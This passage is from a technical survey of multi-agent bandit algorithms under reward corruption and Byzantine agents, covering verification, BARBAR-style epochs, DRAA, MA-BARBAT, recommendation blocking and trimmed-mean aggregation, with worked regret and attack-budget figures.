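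Suppose a product averages 0.9 on one objective and 0.3 on the other. Deducting 0.2 from the weaker objective lowers the equally weighted average by 0.1 and the minimum by 0.2. Deducting 0.2 from both objectives lowers both the average and the minimum by 0.2, at the same cost.

### Messages altered in transit

In *One More Step Towards Reality*, the agents observe true rewards, but an attacker can change each reward by up to ε when an agent sends it over the network. The agents do not know ε.

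The proposed algorithm lets only a few agents explore, chosen so that every other agent is within distance γ of an explorer, where γ is also the distance that messages travel. The other agents copy the nearest explorer's choices as they hear of them, and send back the rewards they receive. Each explorer works in epochs. Within an epoch, it picks arms at random, giving arms that did badly in the previous epoch a lower but nonzero probability. Between epochs, it runs UCB on its own rewards for 2γ rounds while it waits for late messages.

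Besides the corruption term K · M · T · γ · ε, the bound on team regret has two terms for exploration. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, they are

(number of explorers) · K log T / Δ + M · K log log T / Δ,

where Δ is the smallest gap. If the attacker changes all MT rewards by the full ε, the corruption budget is C = MTε and the corruption term is KγC. A larger γ means that the team needs fewer explorers, but it also increases the corruption term. For a known ε, the paper mentions a simpler UCB rule whose corruption term does not contain γ, although its logarithmic term depends less favourably on the network.

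The paper conjectures that a corruption term linear in T is unavoidable, but the result it cites is about single learners whose own rewards are false, which isn't the case here. Agents that ignored all messages would have a team regret of order MK log T / Δ whatever the attacker did, so the conjecture can't hold for every algorithm. By these bounds, using teammates' messages is worthwhile only if ε is below about log T / (TγΔ). With 100,000 rounds, a gap of 0.1 and γ = 1, this threshold is about 0.001.

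The experiment used 50 agents and ten arms, with an average reward of 1 for the best arm and 0.5 for each of the others. The algorithm had lower regret than cooperative UCB over 500 rounds. But the alterations were random amounts of at most 0.01, far too small to make an inferior arm look best, so the experiment did not test a serious attack.

### Buying true rewards

If C grows in proportion to MT, no algorithm that relies only on reported rewards can guarantee sublinear regret. The two-worlds example shows why. If the best arm leads by 0.1, an attacker can hide the lead by lowering that arm's rewards by 0.1 on average. This uses at most 200,000 of the budget over two million pulls, and the agents can then only guess which arm is best. With a budget that is a smaller fixed fraction of MT, the attacker can hide only a smaller lead, so the team loses less per round, but its regret is still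 linear.

To do better, the learner needs some rewards that the attacker cannot change. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* introduced this idea for single learners. In each round, the learner can spend resources to see the true reward of the arm it pulls, for example through a secure connection or an audit. This check, called a verification, supplies the true reward whether or not the attacker changed it, so it doesn't have to detect tampering. The paper leaves open what a learner could do with a check that takes fewer resources but reveals only whether a reward is false.

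The simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, verifies every reward until it can identify the best arm with sufficient confidence. It then pulls that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards, so false rewards never influence its choice. For an inferior arm with gap Δ, it needs on the order of log T / Δ² verifications and loses on the order of log T / Δ in reward. With small probability, it never reaches sufficient confidence and explores until the end. A second algorithm, Secure-UCB, avoids a separate exploration stage and has bounds of the same order.

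The number of verifications has to grow about as fast as log T. If it grows like a smaller power of log T, some attack forces the regret above order log T.

A learner limited to B verifications can have trouble telling nearly equal arms apart. If the attacker's budget is unlimited, every learner has regret of at least order T√(K/B) on some task. With T = 100,000 rounds, K = 5 arms and B = 10,000 verifications, √(K/B) is about 0.02, and the hard tasks are those where the arms' average rewards differ by roughly this amount, which is too little for B checks to detect reliably. If each verification counts as one unit of regret, the sum of regret and verifications is at least of order T^(2/3) in the worst case.

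If the attacker's budget is limited too, a few verified rewards can serve as a reference for the others. Secure-BARBAR verifies the first B/K pulls of each arm, then limits how far later estimates can move from the verified average, which limits the influence of false rewards. Ignoring K and logarithmic factors, its corruption term is the smaller of C and T/√B. With the same 100,000 rounds and 10,000 verifications, the term stops growing once C exceeds about 1,000. This guarantee holds only if the attacker must act before seeing the learner's choice. For an attacker who sees the choice first, the paper outlines a similar result that requires the learner to know C.

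### Certificates for a team

Shi extends verification to teams that share only recommendations. An agent can attach a certificate to the arm it recommends, consisting of a lower and an upper limit for the arm's true average. The agent calculates both limits from verified rewards alone:

verified average ± √( log(2KMT/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of verified rewards for that arm. If the second part, the half-width, is called ε, the true average lies within ε of the verified average for all arms with probability at least 1 − δ.

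Other agents use the certificates to filter recommendations, keeping only those with a narrow interval and a lower limit that compares well with the others. The proof uses a more precise rule, in which the team commits to an arm once that arm's lower limit is at least as high as the upper limit of every other arm. To apply this rule, every agent needs intervals for all K arms, so the agents broadcast each verified reward to the whole team. Each agent can then calculate the intervals itself, which makes the certificates redundant.

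The best arm's lower limit is at least its true average minus 2ε, and a rival's upper limit is at most the rival's true average plus 2ε. The rule is therefore certain to pick the best arm once 4ε is no larger than the smallest gap. Solving for n and multiplying by K gives the total number of verifications:

8K log(2KMT/δ) / (smallest gap)².

The table applies this formula to five arms, 100,000 rounds, a smallest gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.1.

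| Agents | Verifications in total | Per agent | Share of all pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,472 | 64,472 | 64% |
| 20 | 76,455 | 3,823 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 82,893 | 829 | 0.8% |

The total number of verifications barely depends on the number of agents, so each agent in a larger team makes fewer of them. The gap matters much more. Halving it to 0.05 quadruples the total for twenty agents to about 306,000, or 15% of their pulls. The agents don't need to know the gap to apply the rule, but if they run out of verifications before the rule selects an arm, they continue with their ordinary algorithm and lose the guarantee.

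Shi states that with enough verifications, the team's regret no longer depends on C. But before the team commits, the agents also make unverified pulls, choosing those arms from corrupted data. Shi's proof relies on the unjustified assumption that these pulls lose no more than they would without an attack. The team can avoid this problem by doing all its checking at the start, as in Secure-ETC. Twenty agents would verify every reward for the first 3,823 rounds while taking the arms in turn. If the four inferior arms are all 0.1 worse than the best, the team loses about 6,100 in reward during this exploration, compared with 200,000 if an attacker keeps the whole team on one of those arms for the entire run.

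In Shi's simulation with C proportional to MT, certified sharing reduced regret sharply once the number of verifications passed a threshold. Plain recommendations still led to large losses with a moderate number of verifications. The proof's guarantee may not cover these runs, because Shi does not report the gaps. For 20 agents and δ = 0.1, the formula requires more verifications than the run's 200,000 pulls unless the smallest gap is at least 0.13.

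The guarantee also depends on the agents being honest. An attacker who changes only unverified rewards can't forge a certificate, but a dishonest agent could broadcast a made-up reward as verified. Shi's model does not include agents that recommend bad arms on purpose.

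## How do robust algorithms make tampering expensive again?

Robust algorithms keep testing every arm, so an attacker has to falsify rewards throughout the run, not only at the start. For a homogeneous team, the best of these algorithms hold team regret to the order of the corruption budget C plus a term that grows like log² T, and the agents don't need to know C. An attacker who must fix the false rewards before seeing the agents' choices therefore needs a budget proportional to MT to keep all M agents choosing inferior arms.

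### Why false early evidence lasts

Active arm elimination is a standard bandit algorithm that pulls all remaining arms equally often and permanently drops an arm once its upper confidence limit falls below another arm's lower limit. Suppose a shop's best product sells to 60% of visitors and the runner-up to 50%. After 1,000 displays of each, the confidence limits are about 0.09 above and below each product's observed sales rate. If an attacker has erased 300 of the best product's 600 sales, its observed rate is 0.30 and its upper limit is 0.39. The runner-up's lower limit is 0.41, so the shop drops its best product. It then loses 10,000 sales over the next 100,000 visitors, or a million over the next ten million, without the attacker erasing any more sales.

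UCB never formally drops an arm, but it returns to a discredited one so rarely that an attacker can spoil each return cheaply.

A learner that knows C can repair elimination by making each stage of testing last at least on the order of C rounds, which dilutes the false rewards. For the harder case where C is unknown, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, ran several layers of elimination side by side. Each successive layer learns more slowly but is harder to corrupt. Leaving out logarithms, their regret bound is of order K · C · (sum of 1/gap), where an arm's gap is its distance below the best arm. With five arms and four gaps of 0.1, this expression equals 200C.

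### How BARBAR forgets

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced this to KC (5C in the same example) plus a term that doesn't depend on C. Their algorithm, BARBAR, divides the run into epochs and starts with a gap estimate of 1 for every arm. Each epoch m then works as follows.

1. The learner plans n(i) = λ / (gap estimate of i)² pulls for each arm i. The epoch's length N is the sum of these numbers.
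2. In each round, it picks arm i at random with probability n(i)/N.
3. At the end, it divides each arm's total reward in this epoch by n(i) to get an average.
4. It subtracts 1/16 of each arm's old gap estimate from that arm's average, and takes the highest result as a cautious estimate of the best reward.
5. An arm's new gap estimate is its distance below this value, or 2⁻ᵐ if that is larger. The learner then discards the epoch's rewards.

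The constant λ is 1024 · log(8K log₂T / δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The lower limit 2⁻ᵐ halves each epoch, so promising arms get about four times as many pulls in each epoch as in the previous one. Poor arms get few pulls, but they still get some in every epoch.

The random picks in step 2 dilute the attack. Suppose an epoch has 10,000 rounds and the learner plans 100 pulls of a certain arm. An attacker who must act before the learner picks an arm, and who changes this arm's reward from 1 to 0 in 1,000 of the rounds, will affect about ten of the 100 pulls and lower the arm's average by about 0.1. With high probability, corruption of size C in an epoch of N rounds shifts any arm's average by at most 2C/N, apart from ordinary noise, however rarely the learner pulls that arm.

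Step 1 lets the learner recover. Suppose false rewards make the best arm look 0.4 worse than the others. The learner still pulls it λ/0.4² times in the next epoch, and λ is large enough for these pulls to measure the arm's average reward to within 0.4/16, or 0.025. One epoch without tampering therefore corrects most of the error. A larger false gap leads to fewer pulls and so a less precise measurement, which is the only way old corruption can affect later estimates.

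In the proof by Gupta and colleagues, the effect of old corruption shrinks by a factor of eight with each further epoch. The table shows this for an attack of size 1,000 on an epoch of 10,000 rounds, assuming that each epoch is four times as long as the one before. With the real constants, these epochs would be much longer.

| Epoch after the attack | Rounds | Error left by the attack | Error × rounds |
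|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40,000 | 0.2 | 8,000 |
| 2nd | 160,000 | 0.025 | 4,000 |
| 3rd | 640,000 | 0.0031 | 2,000 |
| 4th | 2,560,000 | 0.0004 | 1,000 |

The last column gives an upper bound, up to a constant, on the extra loss from one inferior arm. The bound halves each epoch because the error shrinks eightfold while the epoch's length grows fourfold. The column adds up to less than 16,000, or 16 times the attacker's budget, however long the run lasts. Summing over the arms gives the term KC.

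### Why epochs need a fixed length

BARBAR can actually incur the factor K in its bound, because an attacker can lengthen an epoch. In an example from the paper's appendix, one of 20 arms always pays 1 and the others pay 0. The attacker uses 10,000 units of corruption to make the good arm pay 0 throughout an epoch of 10,000 rounds. All arms then look equally good, so the learner plans the maximum of about 40,000 pulls for each. The next epoch lasts about 800,000 rounds, 760,000 of them on worthless arms.

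Later algorithms fix the length of every epoch in advance. If the next epoch has 40,000 rounds whatever the attacker does, splitting them evenly among 20 arms wastes 38,000 rounds, about four times the budget instead of 76 times. Fixed epochs also work well for teams, because all agents can start and finish each epoch together without negotiating.

### Dividing the arms among agents

In 2021, Liu and colleagues extended this approach to homogeneous teams with no more agents than arms. Each agent tests only a few arms, and a leader combines the results. With ten agents and 20 arms, each agent gets two arms of its own plus the one that currently looks best. This keeps total communication to order K log T.

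After each epoch, the leader sorts the arms into active and bad ones, using an error level ε that starts at 1/14 and halves every epoch. An active arm becomes bad if its average is more than 14ε below the most optimistic estimate for any active arm. A bad arm keeps the error level from its last active epoch and gets about the same number of pulls in every epoch, even though each epoch is four times as long as the last. The leader considers reactivating a bad arm if its average comes within four times that old error level of the best active arm. The arm must then also pass the current 14ε test, so an attacker who wants to bring back a poor arm has to make it look nearly as good as the best. Without corruption, the leader almost never reconsiders a bad arm.

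The bound on team regret is of order

M · C + K log T · log(MT) / (smallest gap).

The factor M probably comes from the division of labour. Suppose the best arm leads by 0.1 and only one of the ten agents tests it, in an epoch of 1,000 rounds. An attacker can hide the lead by lowering that agent's rewards for the arm by 0.1 per round, for a total of 100. If all ten agents then choose inferior arms for the next 4,000 rounds, the team loses 4,000, or 4M times the attacker's budget. If all ten had tested the arm as much as that one agent did, hiding the lead would have taken 1,000, and the same loss would have been four times the budget. Liu and colleagues left open the gap between MC and the unavoidable loss of order C.

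### DRAA and arms that few agents share

In November 2024, Ghaffari and colleagues closed this gap for homogeneous teams with DRAA, an algorithm that also handles heterogeneous teams. In DRAA, each agent again separates the arms in its own set into active and bad. It gives most of its pulls to active arms, but pulls bad arms enough to reveal any that were misclassified. Epochs have fixed lengths and agents communicate only between them, so the team makes about M log T broadcasts.

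The main change is in how the team combines its data. In Liu and colleagues' algorithm, the leader takes a plain average of the estimates from all agents that tested an arm. Suppose an arm always pays 1, and one agent has pulled it ten times and another 1,000 times. If an attacker turns the first agent's ten rewards into zeros, the plain average of the two estimates falls from 1 to 0.5. Weighted by the number of pulls, the average falls only to about 0.99. DRAA uses a weighted average, which prevents an attacker from gaining so much influence through an agent with little data. A naive estimator would leave a corruption term of order MC, but with the weights the term is

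(M / M_min) · C,

where M_min is the smallest number of agents that share an arm. In a homogeneous team, M_min equals M and the term is C. If the rarest product is available at four of twenty websites, the term is 5C, and if it is available at only one, 20C.

When few agents test an arm, the attacker has fewer honest rewards to outweigh. But false rewards for a product that only four sites stock can directly mislead only those four, so the bound may overstate the damage. Ghaffari and colleagues do not settle whether a heterogeneous team can avoid the extra factor.

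### A team that explores in step

*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) keeps BARBAR's rule for inferior arms but gives all remaining pulls in a fixed-length epoch to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. The algorithm is called BARBAT for a single learner and MA-BARBAT for a homogeneous team. In the team version, every agent picks arms with the same probabilities. At the end of each epoch, each agent broadcasts its total reward for every arm, and all agents compute the same new gap estimates. This takes about M log(MT) broadcasts and needs no leader.

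An attacker may have promoted the arm that gets so many pulls, but the team's resulting loss stays below five times the attacker's budget, however many agents there are. To hide a lead of 0.1 from twenty agents for 10,000 rounds, an attacker who moves first has to change rewards by about 0.1 per agent in each round, which takes a budget of about 20,000. The next epoch is between 4 and 4.67 times as long, so the team loses at most about 93,000 in it.

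Hu and Chen bound the regret of each agent by order C/M plus 1/M of the logarithmic terms. Multiplied by M, this gives a team regret of order C plus

log(MT) · log(KMT) · (sum of 1/gap) + K log(1/Δ) · log(KM/Δ) / Δ,

where Δ is the smallest gap. The last term does not grow with T. They present the single-learner version as the answer to Gupta and colleagues' question of whether the factor K is avoidable. Liu and colleagues had claimed the same in 2021, with a bound in which every arm counts as if it had the smallest gap. DRAA's bound has this feature too. With one rival 0.01 worse than the best arm and three rivals 0.5 worse, K/Δ is 500 and the sum of 1/gap is 106, so Hu and Chen's main logarithmic term is nearly five times smaller.

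### The bounds in one unit

Liu and colleagues' corruption term, MC, measures regret for the whole team, but two later papers list it beside figures for a single agent. Liu and colleagues define regret as a sum over all agents and rounds, and C as the total corruption across all agents, so the average per agent is C. Hu and Chen's comparison table lists MC beside the single-agent terms of C/M for DRAA and MA-BARBAT, and Hu and colleagues repeat this in a table of individual regret. The later algorithms therefore improve the corruption term by a factor of M, not by M² as the tables suggest.

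The next table gives every corruption term as team regret, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column shows the smallest budget at which the bound permits linear regret for all agents.

| Algorithm | Team | Corruption term | Minimum budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered elimination (2018) | one learner | K · C · (sum of 1/gap) | T / (K · sum of 1/gap) |
| BARBAR (2019) | one learner | K · C | T / K |
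| Leader with divided arms (2021) | homogeneous | M · C | T |
| DRAA (2024) | heterogeneous | (M / M_min) · C | M_min · T |
| DRAA (2024) | homogeneous | C | M · T |
| MA-BARBAT (2025) | homogeneous | C | M · T |

### What an attacker would have to spend

The last column is deduced from upper bounds on regret, and the papers don't state it. If team regret is at most of order C plus a logarithmic term, an attacker who wants all M agents to lose a constant amount per round needs C to be at least of order MT. Against unprotected CO-UCB, order K log T is enough. For five arms, twenty agents and 100,000 rounds, MT is two million, while the leading cost of the CO-UCB attack was about 2,760. These figures illustrate how the costs grow and are not exact budgets, because the constants in the robust algorithms' bounds are large.

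Doubling the number of agents also doubles the required budget for DRAA in a homogeneous team and for MA-BARBAT, whereas the budget for attacking CO-UCB does not grow with the team. Under Liu and colleagues' bound, the required budget stays at order T regardless of the number of agents. In a heterogeneous team, DRAA guarantees only M_min · T, so as long as only one website stocks some product, adding more sites does not raise the guaranteed budget. An actual attack may need more than the guaranteed budget, because an upper bound on regret can be loose.

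Hu and Chen bound each agent's regret by at most order C/M plus logarithmic terms. This leads to the stronger conclusion that an attacker needs a budget of order MT to mislead even one agent. A budget of order T would be enough to mislead an isolated learner with the same kind of protection. Pooling therefore makes each member of an MA-BARBAT team harder to mislead, which is the opposite of its effect in CO-UCB.

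The comparison with CO-UCB is fair even though Zuo and colleagues' attacker sees the chosen arm before acting, while these defences assume an attacker who moves first. Past data determine CO-UCB's choices, apart from any random tie-breaking. An attacker who knows the data can therefore predict the next arm and falsify only that arm's reward, so moving first doesn't require more tampering.

The defences also assume that all rewards, genuine or falsified, lie between 0 and 1. A system that relies on these bounds would have to reject a recorded sale of −5 before averaging.

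### Why some loss is unavoidable

No algorithm can entirely remove the dependence on C. Gupta and colleagues show this with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the attacker tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads, so the expected corruption is C. The rewards observed in these rounds contain no information about which arm is better, so the learner can only guess and also loses about C, even if it knows C.

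The example extends to a team. If the attacker swaps the rewards of all M agents in the first 2C/M rounds, it can again falsify 2C pulls, with an expected corruption of C and an expected loss of C. Sharing doesn't help the agents, because their messages contain only coin tosses. An attacker who continues for the whole run needs a budget of about MT/2 and forces linear regret on every agent. Up to constants, therefore, no algorithm can protect a homogeneous team better than DRAA and MA-BARBAT do against an attacker who moves first.

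### Attackers who see the choice first

These bounds do not cover an attacker who sees each pick before acting. In the earlier example with 100 planned pulls in 10,000 rounds, such an attacker can spoil all 100 pulls at a cost of at most 100, while one who acts before seeing the picks spoils about ten at a cost of 1,000.

Low regret helps this attacker, as it did against the single learners that Wang and colleagues studied. If the number of arms and their apparent gaps stay fixed, a robust team that has accepted the target as its best arm pulls the other arms only about log² T times in total. The attack cost is therefore probably polylogarithmic in T and nearly independent of the number of agents. Nobody has proved this for DRAA or MA-BARBAT, but the theorems for those algorithms do not rule it out.

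A single learner can gain some protection by exploring more. If it does not know the attacker's budget C, a known guarantee bounds its regret against this stronger attacker at order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithms. With K = 5 arms and T = 100,000 rounds, KC² reaches T at a budget of about 141, whereas BARBAR's corruption term KC reaches T only at 20,000 if the attacker moves before the learner. The extra exploration leads to regret of order √(KT) even when nobody attacks.

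### The price when nobody attacks

Without corruption, the regret of BARBAR and its successors grows like log² T, while that of UCB grows like log T. At 100,000 rounds, the extra logarithm is a factor of 11.5. Single-learner follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) methods have regret that grows only like log T, plus a corruption term of order C. They choose probabilities by solving an optimisation problem in every round. Liu and colleagues estimate that a team using these methods would need communication of order MKT, because its agents would have to share their observations every round.

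The constants matter more than the logarithm in a run of moderate length. For example, twenty agents might use MA-BARBAT to choose among five arms, four of which are each 0.1 worse than the best. With the constants in Hu and Chen's theorem, the first four epochs last about 1,130, 4,930, 21,280 and 91,330 rounds. During these epochs, the lower limit on the gap estimates is larger than 0.1, so the agents almost certainly divide their pulls evenly among the five arms. They begin to favour the best arm only after about 119,000 rounds. In a run of 100,000 rounds, the team therefore loses about 160,000 in reward without any attack, where the maximum possible loss is 200,000. For CO-UCB with α = 3, the standard analysis gives an upper bound of about 2,760 on the loss in the same task.

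An implementation could use much smaller constants, but the theorem would no longer cover it. A team with a short run may do better with CO-UCB if it has good reason to trust its data.

MA-BARBAT agents, however, communicate much less than CO-UCB agents. In 100,000 rounds, the twenty MA-BARBAT agents complete three epochs and make 60 broadcasts, each containing five totals, while CO-UCB agents make two million.

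### Experiments

Hu and colleagues ran the most direct experimental comparison of these defences. Their own algorithm, DeMABAR, applies the same principle to teams without a central server. In the comparison, an adversary could corrupt the rewards of any agent in a centralised team. They compared DRAA and MA-BARBAT with BARBAR and an FTRL method that each agent ran alone, and with a decentralised UCB algorithm designed to resist Byzantine agents. They measured total regret over all agents, averaged over 50 runs, and left out Liu and colleagues' algorithm because DRAA improves on it.

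The arms' average rewards lay between 0.1 and 0.9, and individual rewards varied around each average with a standard deviation of only 0.01. One uncorrupted pull therefore reveals an arm's average to within about 0.01, whereas the same precision could take 2,500 pulls if the rewards were purchases recorded as 0 or 1. The experiment thus mainly tests recovery from false rewards, with little of the ordinary uncertainty a real shop would face. Its two corruption scenarios are enough to compare the defences but not to show how the budget needed to defeat them grows with the number of agents.

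## Can a team ignore a corrupted minority?

A team can largely ignore a corrupted minority if its agents test recommendations themselves or discard extreme reports. The robust algorithms in the previous section assume an attacker who can reach every agent but has a budget for its total changes. The methods here allow false reports of any size, but most require more than half of the agents reporting to a learner to be uncorrupted, so an attacker who wants to do more damage has to corrupt more agents.

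An agent that unknowingly passes on false rewards looks the same to its teammates as one that lies. A Byzantine agent may send any message, including any that a deceived agent would send. Guarantees against Byzantine agents therefore also cover the one-agent attack on CO-UCB, although they usually protect only the agents that the attacker has not reached.

### How one bad adviser cancels the benefit

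In GosInE, one of the algorithms compared in the first section, agents share only arm numbers. Each of the n agents permanently explores its own share of about K/n arms and has room for two recommended arms. At the end of each phase, each agent receives the number of the arm that a random teammate pulled most. If that arm is new to the agent, it replaces the weaker of the two recommended arms. The best arm eventually spreads through the whole team, so each agent has to explore only about K/n arms instead of K.

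*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) shows that a single malicious agent can cancel this benefit just by recommending arms at random. Over time, each honest agent hears about every inferior arm, and UCB pulls each of them on the order of log T / gap² times. An honest agent's regret is then of order K log T / gap, the same as if it learned alone, however many honest teammates it has.

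This result describes very long runs. Suppose there are 25 honest agents, one malicious agent and 100 arms, and the phases end at rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. In ten million rounds, each honest agent asks for 3,162 recommendations. About 126 of them come from the malicious agent, and those 126 name about 72 different arms. In 100,000 rounds, the malicious agent gets only about 13 chances to mislead each teammate.

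### Blocking bad advisers

In Vial and colleagues' remedy, agents temporarily block others whose recommendations perform poorly. An agent that receives a recommendation at the end of phase j − 1 tries the recommended arm in phase j. If it pulls another arm more often in that phase, it stops asking the recommender until phase j^η, where η is a setting greater than 1.

With η = 2 and the phases above, an agent whose recommendation fails in phase 10 (round 100) is blocked until phase 100 (round 10,000). If it makes another bad recommendation right after that block ends, it is blocked until about phase 10,000 (round 100 million). Blocks have to start short because honest agents also recommend poor arms while they have little data, and one of them may later be the only source of the best arm. They have to get longer to stop malicious agents from repeatedly coming back with more bad arms.

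With n honest and m malicious agents, the regret of each honest agent is at most of order

(m + K/n) · log T / gap,

or K log T / gap if that is smaller. The proof counts how many bad recommendations a malicious agent can make once the honest agents have found the best arm. Each one leads to a block that squares the round number, so between rounds T^(1/K) and T there is time for only about log₂ K of them, or seven for 100 arms. Before round T^(1/K), a malicious agent can make more. But even exploring all K arms until then adds only about K · log(T^(1/K)) / gap, which equals log T / gap. A more careful count removes the factor log K from the final bound.

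The table gives the bounds for 100 arms, 25 honest agents, a gap of 0.1 and ten million rounds, leaving out constants.

| Situation | Arms to explore | Regret per honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 100 | 16,118 |
| Collaboration, no malicious agents | 4 | 645 |
| Ten malicious agents, no blocking | 100 | 16,118 |
| Ten malicious agents, with blocking | 14 | 2,257 |

With the theorem's constants and η = 2, the log T term with ten malicious agents is 41% of the term for an agent learning alone, rather than 14%. It stays below the single-agent term with up to 29 malicious agents, which is more than the number of honest agents. Blocking does not need an honest majority because each agent tests recommended arms on its own rewards, so a bad recommendation only wastes some pulls.

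The theorem's bound also includes a term that does not grow with T. For these settings, this term exceeds 10²⁰, ignoring constants, so the full bound is too large to be useful for ten million rounds. The best arm must belong to the permanent share of at least one honest agent, or the honest agents may never try it. If the agents choose their shares at random, increasing each share from four arms to 19 reduces this risk to at most 1%.

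Vial and colleagues also simulated 25 honest and 10 malicious agents with 100 arms. The malicious agents recommended either random arms or whichever inferior arm the honest agent had tried least. Blocking cut regret by more than half. With blocking, regret was closer to that of a team that knew from the start which agents were malicious than to that of agents learning alone.

### When honest agents block each other

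The analysis of this rule assumes that every agent can contact every other. In *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022), the same researchers showed that their rule can fail badly on a sparse network. In their example, n honest agents choose among n arms. The honest agents form a line, and each is also connected to the same malicious agent. The honest agent at the far end has nearly linear regret, at least of order T / log⁷ T after T rounds, until T is of order exp(exp(n/3)). Ignoring constants, that is about 1,600 rounds for six honest agents, 500 million for nine and 5 × 10²³ for twelve.

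The malicious agent causes this delay by getting honest agents to block each other. Suppose it recommends a fairly good arm to agent 5, and agent 4 then honestly recommends a slightly worse one. Agent 5 keeps pulling the better arm, so agent 4's recommendation fails the test and agent 5 blocks agent 4. If agent 4 learns about the best arm while blocked, it can't tell agent 5. On a complete network, agent 5 could hear about the best arm from another agent, but on a line it depends on agent 4.

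The delays compound along the line because a block that begins in phase j lasts until phase j^η. With η = 2, a block that begins in phase 10 ends in phase 100. If the next agent has just blocked its neighbour, the best arm is delayed until phase 10,000, and two more such blocks delay it until phase 10¹⁶.

The 2022 rule adds a second condition. An agent blocks a recommender only if the recommended arm performs poorly and the agent's own estimate of the best arm has not changed recently. In the example, agent 5's estimate has just changed, so it doesn't block agent 4. As the honest agents' estimates settle, these agents stop blocking each other, and the best arm reaches them all in polynomial time if they form a connected network.

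The long-run regret of an agent then depends only on the malicious agents next to it. It is of order

(malicious neighbours + K/n) · log T / gap,

plus a term that does not grow with T. With the figures in the table, an agent that has only one of the ten malicious agents as a neighbour has a log T term of about 806 instead of 2,257.

Vial and colleagues also simulated random networks. When each possible link existed with probability 1/2, the old rule could do worse than no blocking, and at 1/4 it could do worse than agents learning alone. The new rule had lower regret than the algorithm without blocking at every density they tried. It also did better than the old rule on average, except on the densest networks.

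### Trimming the reports

When agents share only recommendations, they waste data because each one has to measure every suggested arm itself. Agents that exchange average rewards can learn faster, but a false average enters their estimates directly. A trimmed mean limits the damage by discarding the f highest and the f lowest reports and averaging the rest.

Suppose seven websites report the sales rate of one product. Six honest sites report 0.57, 0.58, 0.60, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.64, and the seventh sends a false report. The trimmed mean in the table discards the highest and lowest reports.

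| False report | Plain mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.200 | 0.592 |
| 0.575 | 0.596 | 0.593 |
| 5 | 1.229 | 0.606 |

Trimming either removes the false report or leaves one that falls between two honest values, so the attacker can shift the estimate by at most about 0.01, however extreme the false report is. CO-UCB's pooled estimate has no such limit.

The method works only if f is at least the number of false reports and there are more than 2f reports in total. No rule of this kind works if half of the reports may be false, because the false half can look exactly like honest reports on a different product. Each honest agent also needs enough data of its own, or the honest reports will vary too much to limit the effect of the false ones.

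### A guarantee of doing no worse than alone

*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023) combined trimming with UCB on a network without a server. In every round, each agent sends its neighbours its own average reward and number of pulls for every arm. Each agent knows f, the largest number of Byzantine neighbours any agent may have.

For each arm, an agent uses a neighbour's average only if κ times the neighbour's reported number of pulls is at least the agent's own number, where κ is a setting between 1 and 2. Averages from fewer pulls are too uncertain. If more than 2f neighbours remain, the agent trims their averages and averages the rest with its own. Otherwise it uses only its own data. The agents do not pass on these combined averages, because a small error caused by a Byzantine agent could then build up from round to round.

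The combined average is more accurate, so the agent can explore less. Its allowance for uncertainty is √(2g log t / n), where n is its own number of pulls and

g = κ/4 + κ / (4(B + 1)) + 1 / (B + 1)².

Here B is the number of neighbours left after trimming, and g is 1 if the agent relies on its own data. Suppose twenty agents can all contact each other, with f = 2 and κ = 1.2. If an agent drops no neighbour for having too little data, B is 15 and g is about 0.32, which reduces the leading term of the regret bound to about a third. g never falls below 1/4, however large the team is, so the guaranteed gain is at most a factor of four. Pooling without an attack can divide each agent's regret by M.

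Under this algorithm, a normal agent's regret bound is never worse than that of UCB1, the standard version of UCB for a single learner. If every agent has at least 3f + 1 neighbours, the bound for all normal agents together is strictly better. At most f neighbours can be Byzantine, so at least 2f + 1 are normal. The normal agent with the fewest pulls of an arm keeps all its normal neighbours after the first filter, which is enough for trimming to work.

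In an experiment with four arms and five agents, one Byzantine agent reported averages that made the second-best arm look best. All four normal agents still had lower regret over 10,000 rounds than a UCB learner working alone. In a second experiment, with ten agents, two of them Byzantine, regret was lower on fixed networks with more links. But when the links changed at random, the agents sometimes did worse than they would have alone, although a theorem in the paper implies the opposite. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible gap between theory and practice.

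The guarantee covers normal agents with true rewards. An agent always includes its own average, so this algorithm does not protect an honest agent whose own rewards are false.

### A floor that more agents cannot lower

If a fixed share of agents is corrupted, adding more agents improves the team's estimates only up to a point. Mitra, Adibi and colleagues found this limit for linear bandits in *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (2022). In a linear bandit, each arm has d known features, such as a product's price and size, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for all arms, so pulling one arm also provides information about other arms.

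In the algorithm, a central server divides the run into phases and sets how often the agents pull each remaining arm. Each agent estimates the weights from its own rewards and sends the estimate to the server. The server uses each agent's weights to estimate every arm's reward, takes the median across agents, and drops arms whose median is clearly below the highest. The margin for error in this comparison is proportional to 1 + α√M, where α is the corrupted share of the agents. The server needs α as an input, and α must be below one half.

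Leaving out logarithms, the regret of each honest agent is of order

(α + 1/√M) · √(dT),

compared with √(dT) for an agent alone. The table shows the factor before √(dT).

| Agents | No corruption | 10% corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

If 10% of the agents report extremely low values, the median of all reports is roughly the 44th percentile of the honest ones. For normally distributed errors, the median is about 0.14 standard deviations too low. Adding agents doesn't change this shift if the corrupted share stays at 10%. Only more pulls by each agent reduce it, by making the honest reports cluster more tightly.

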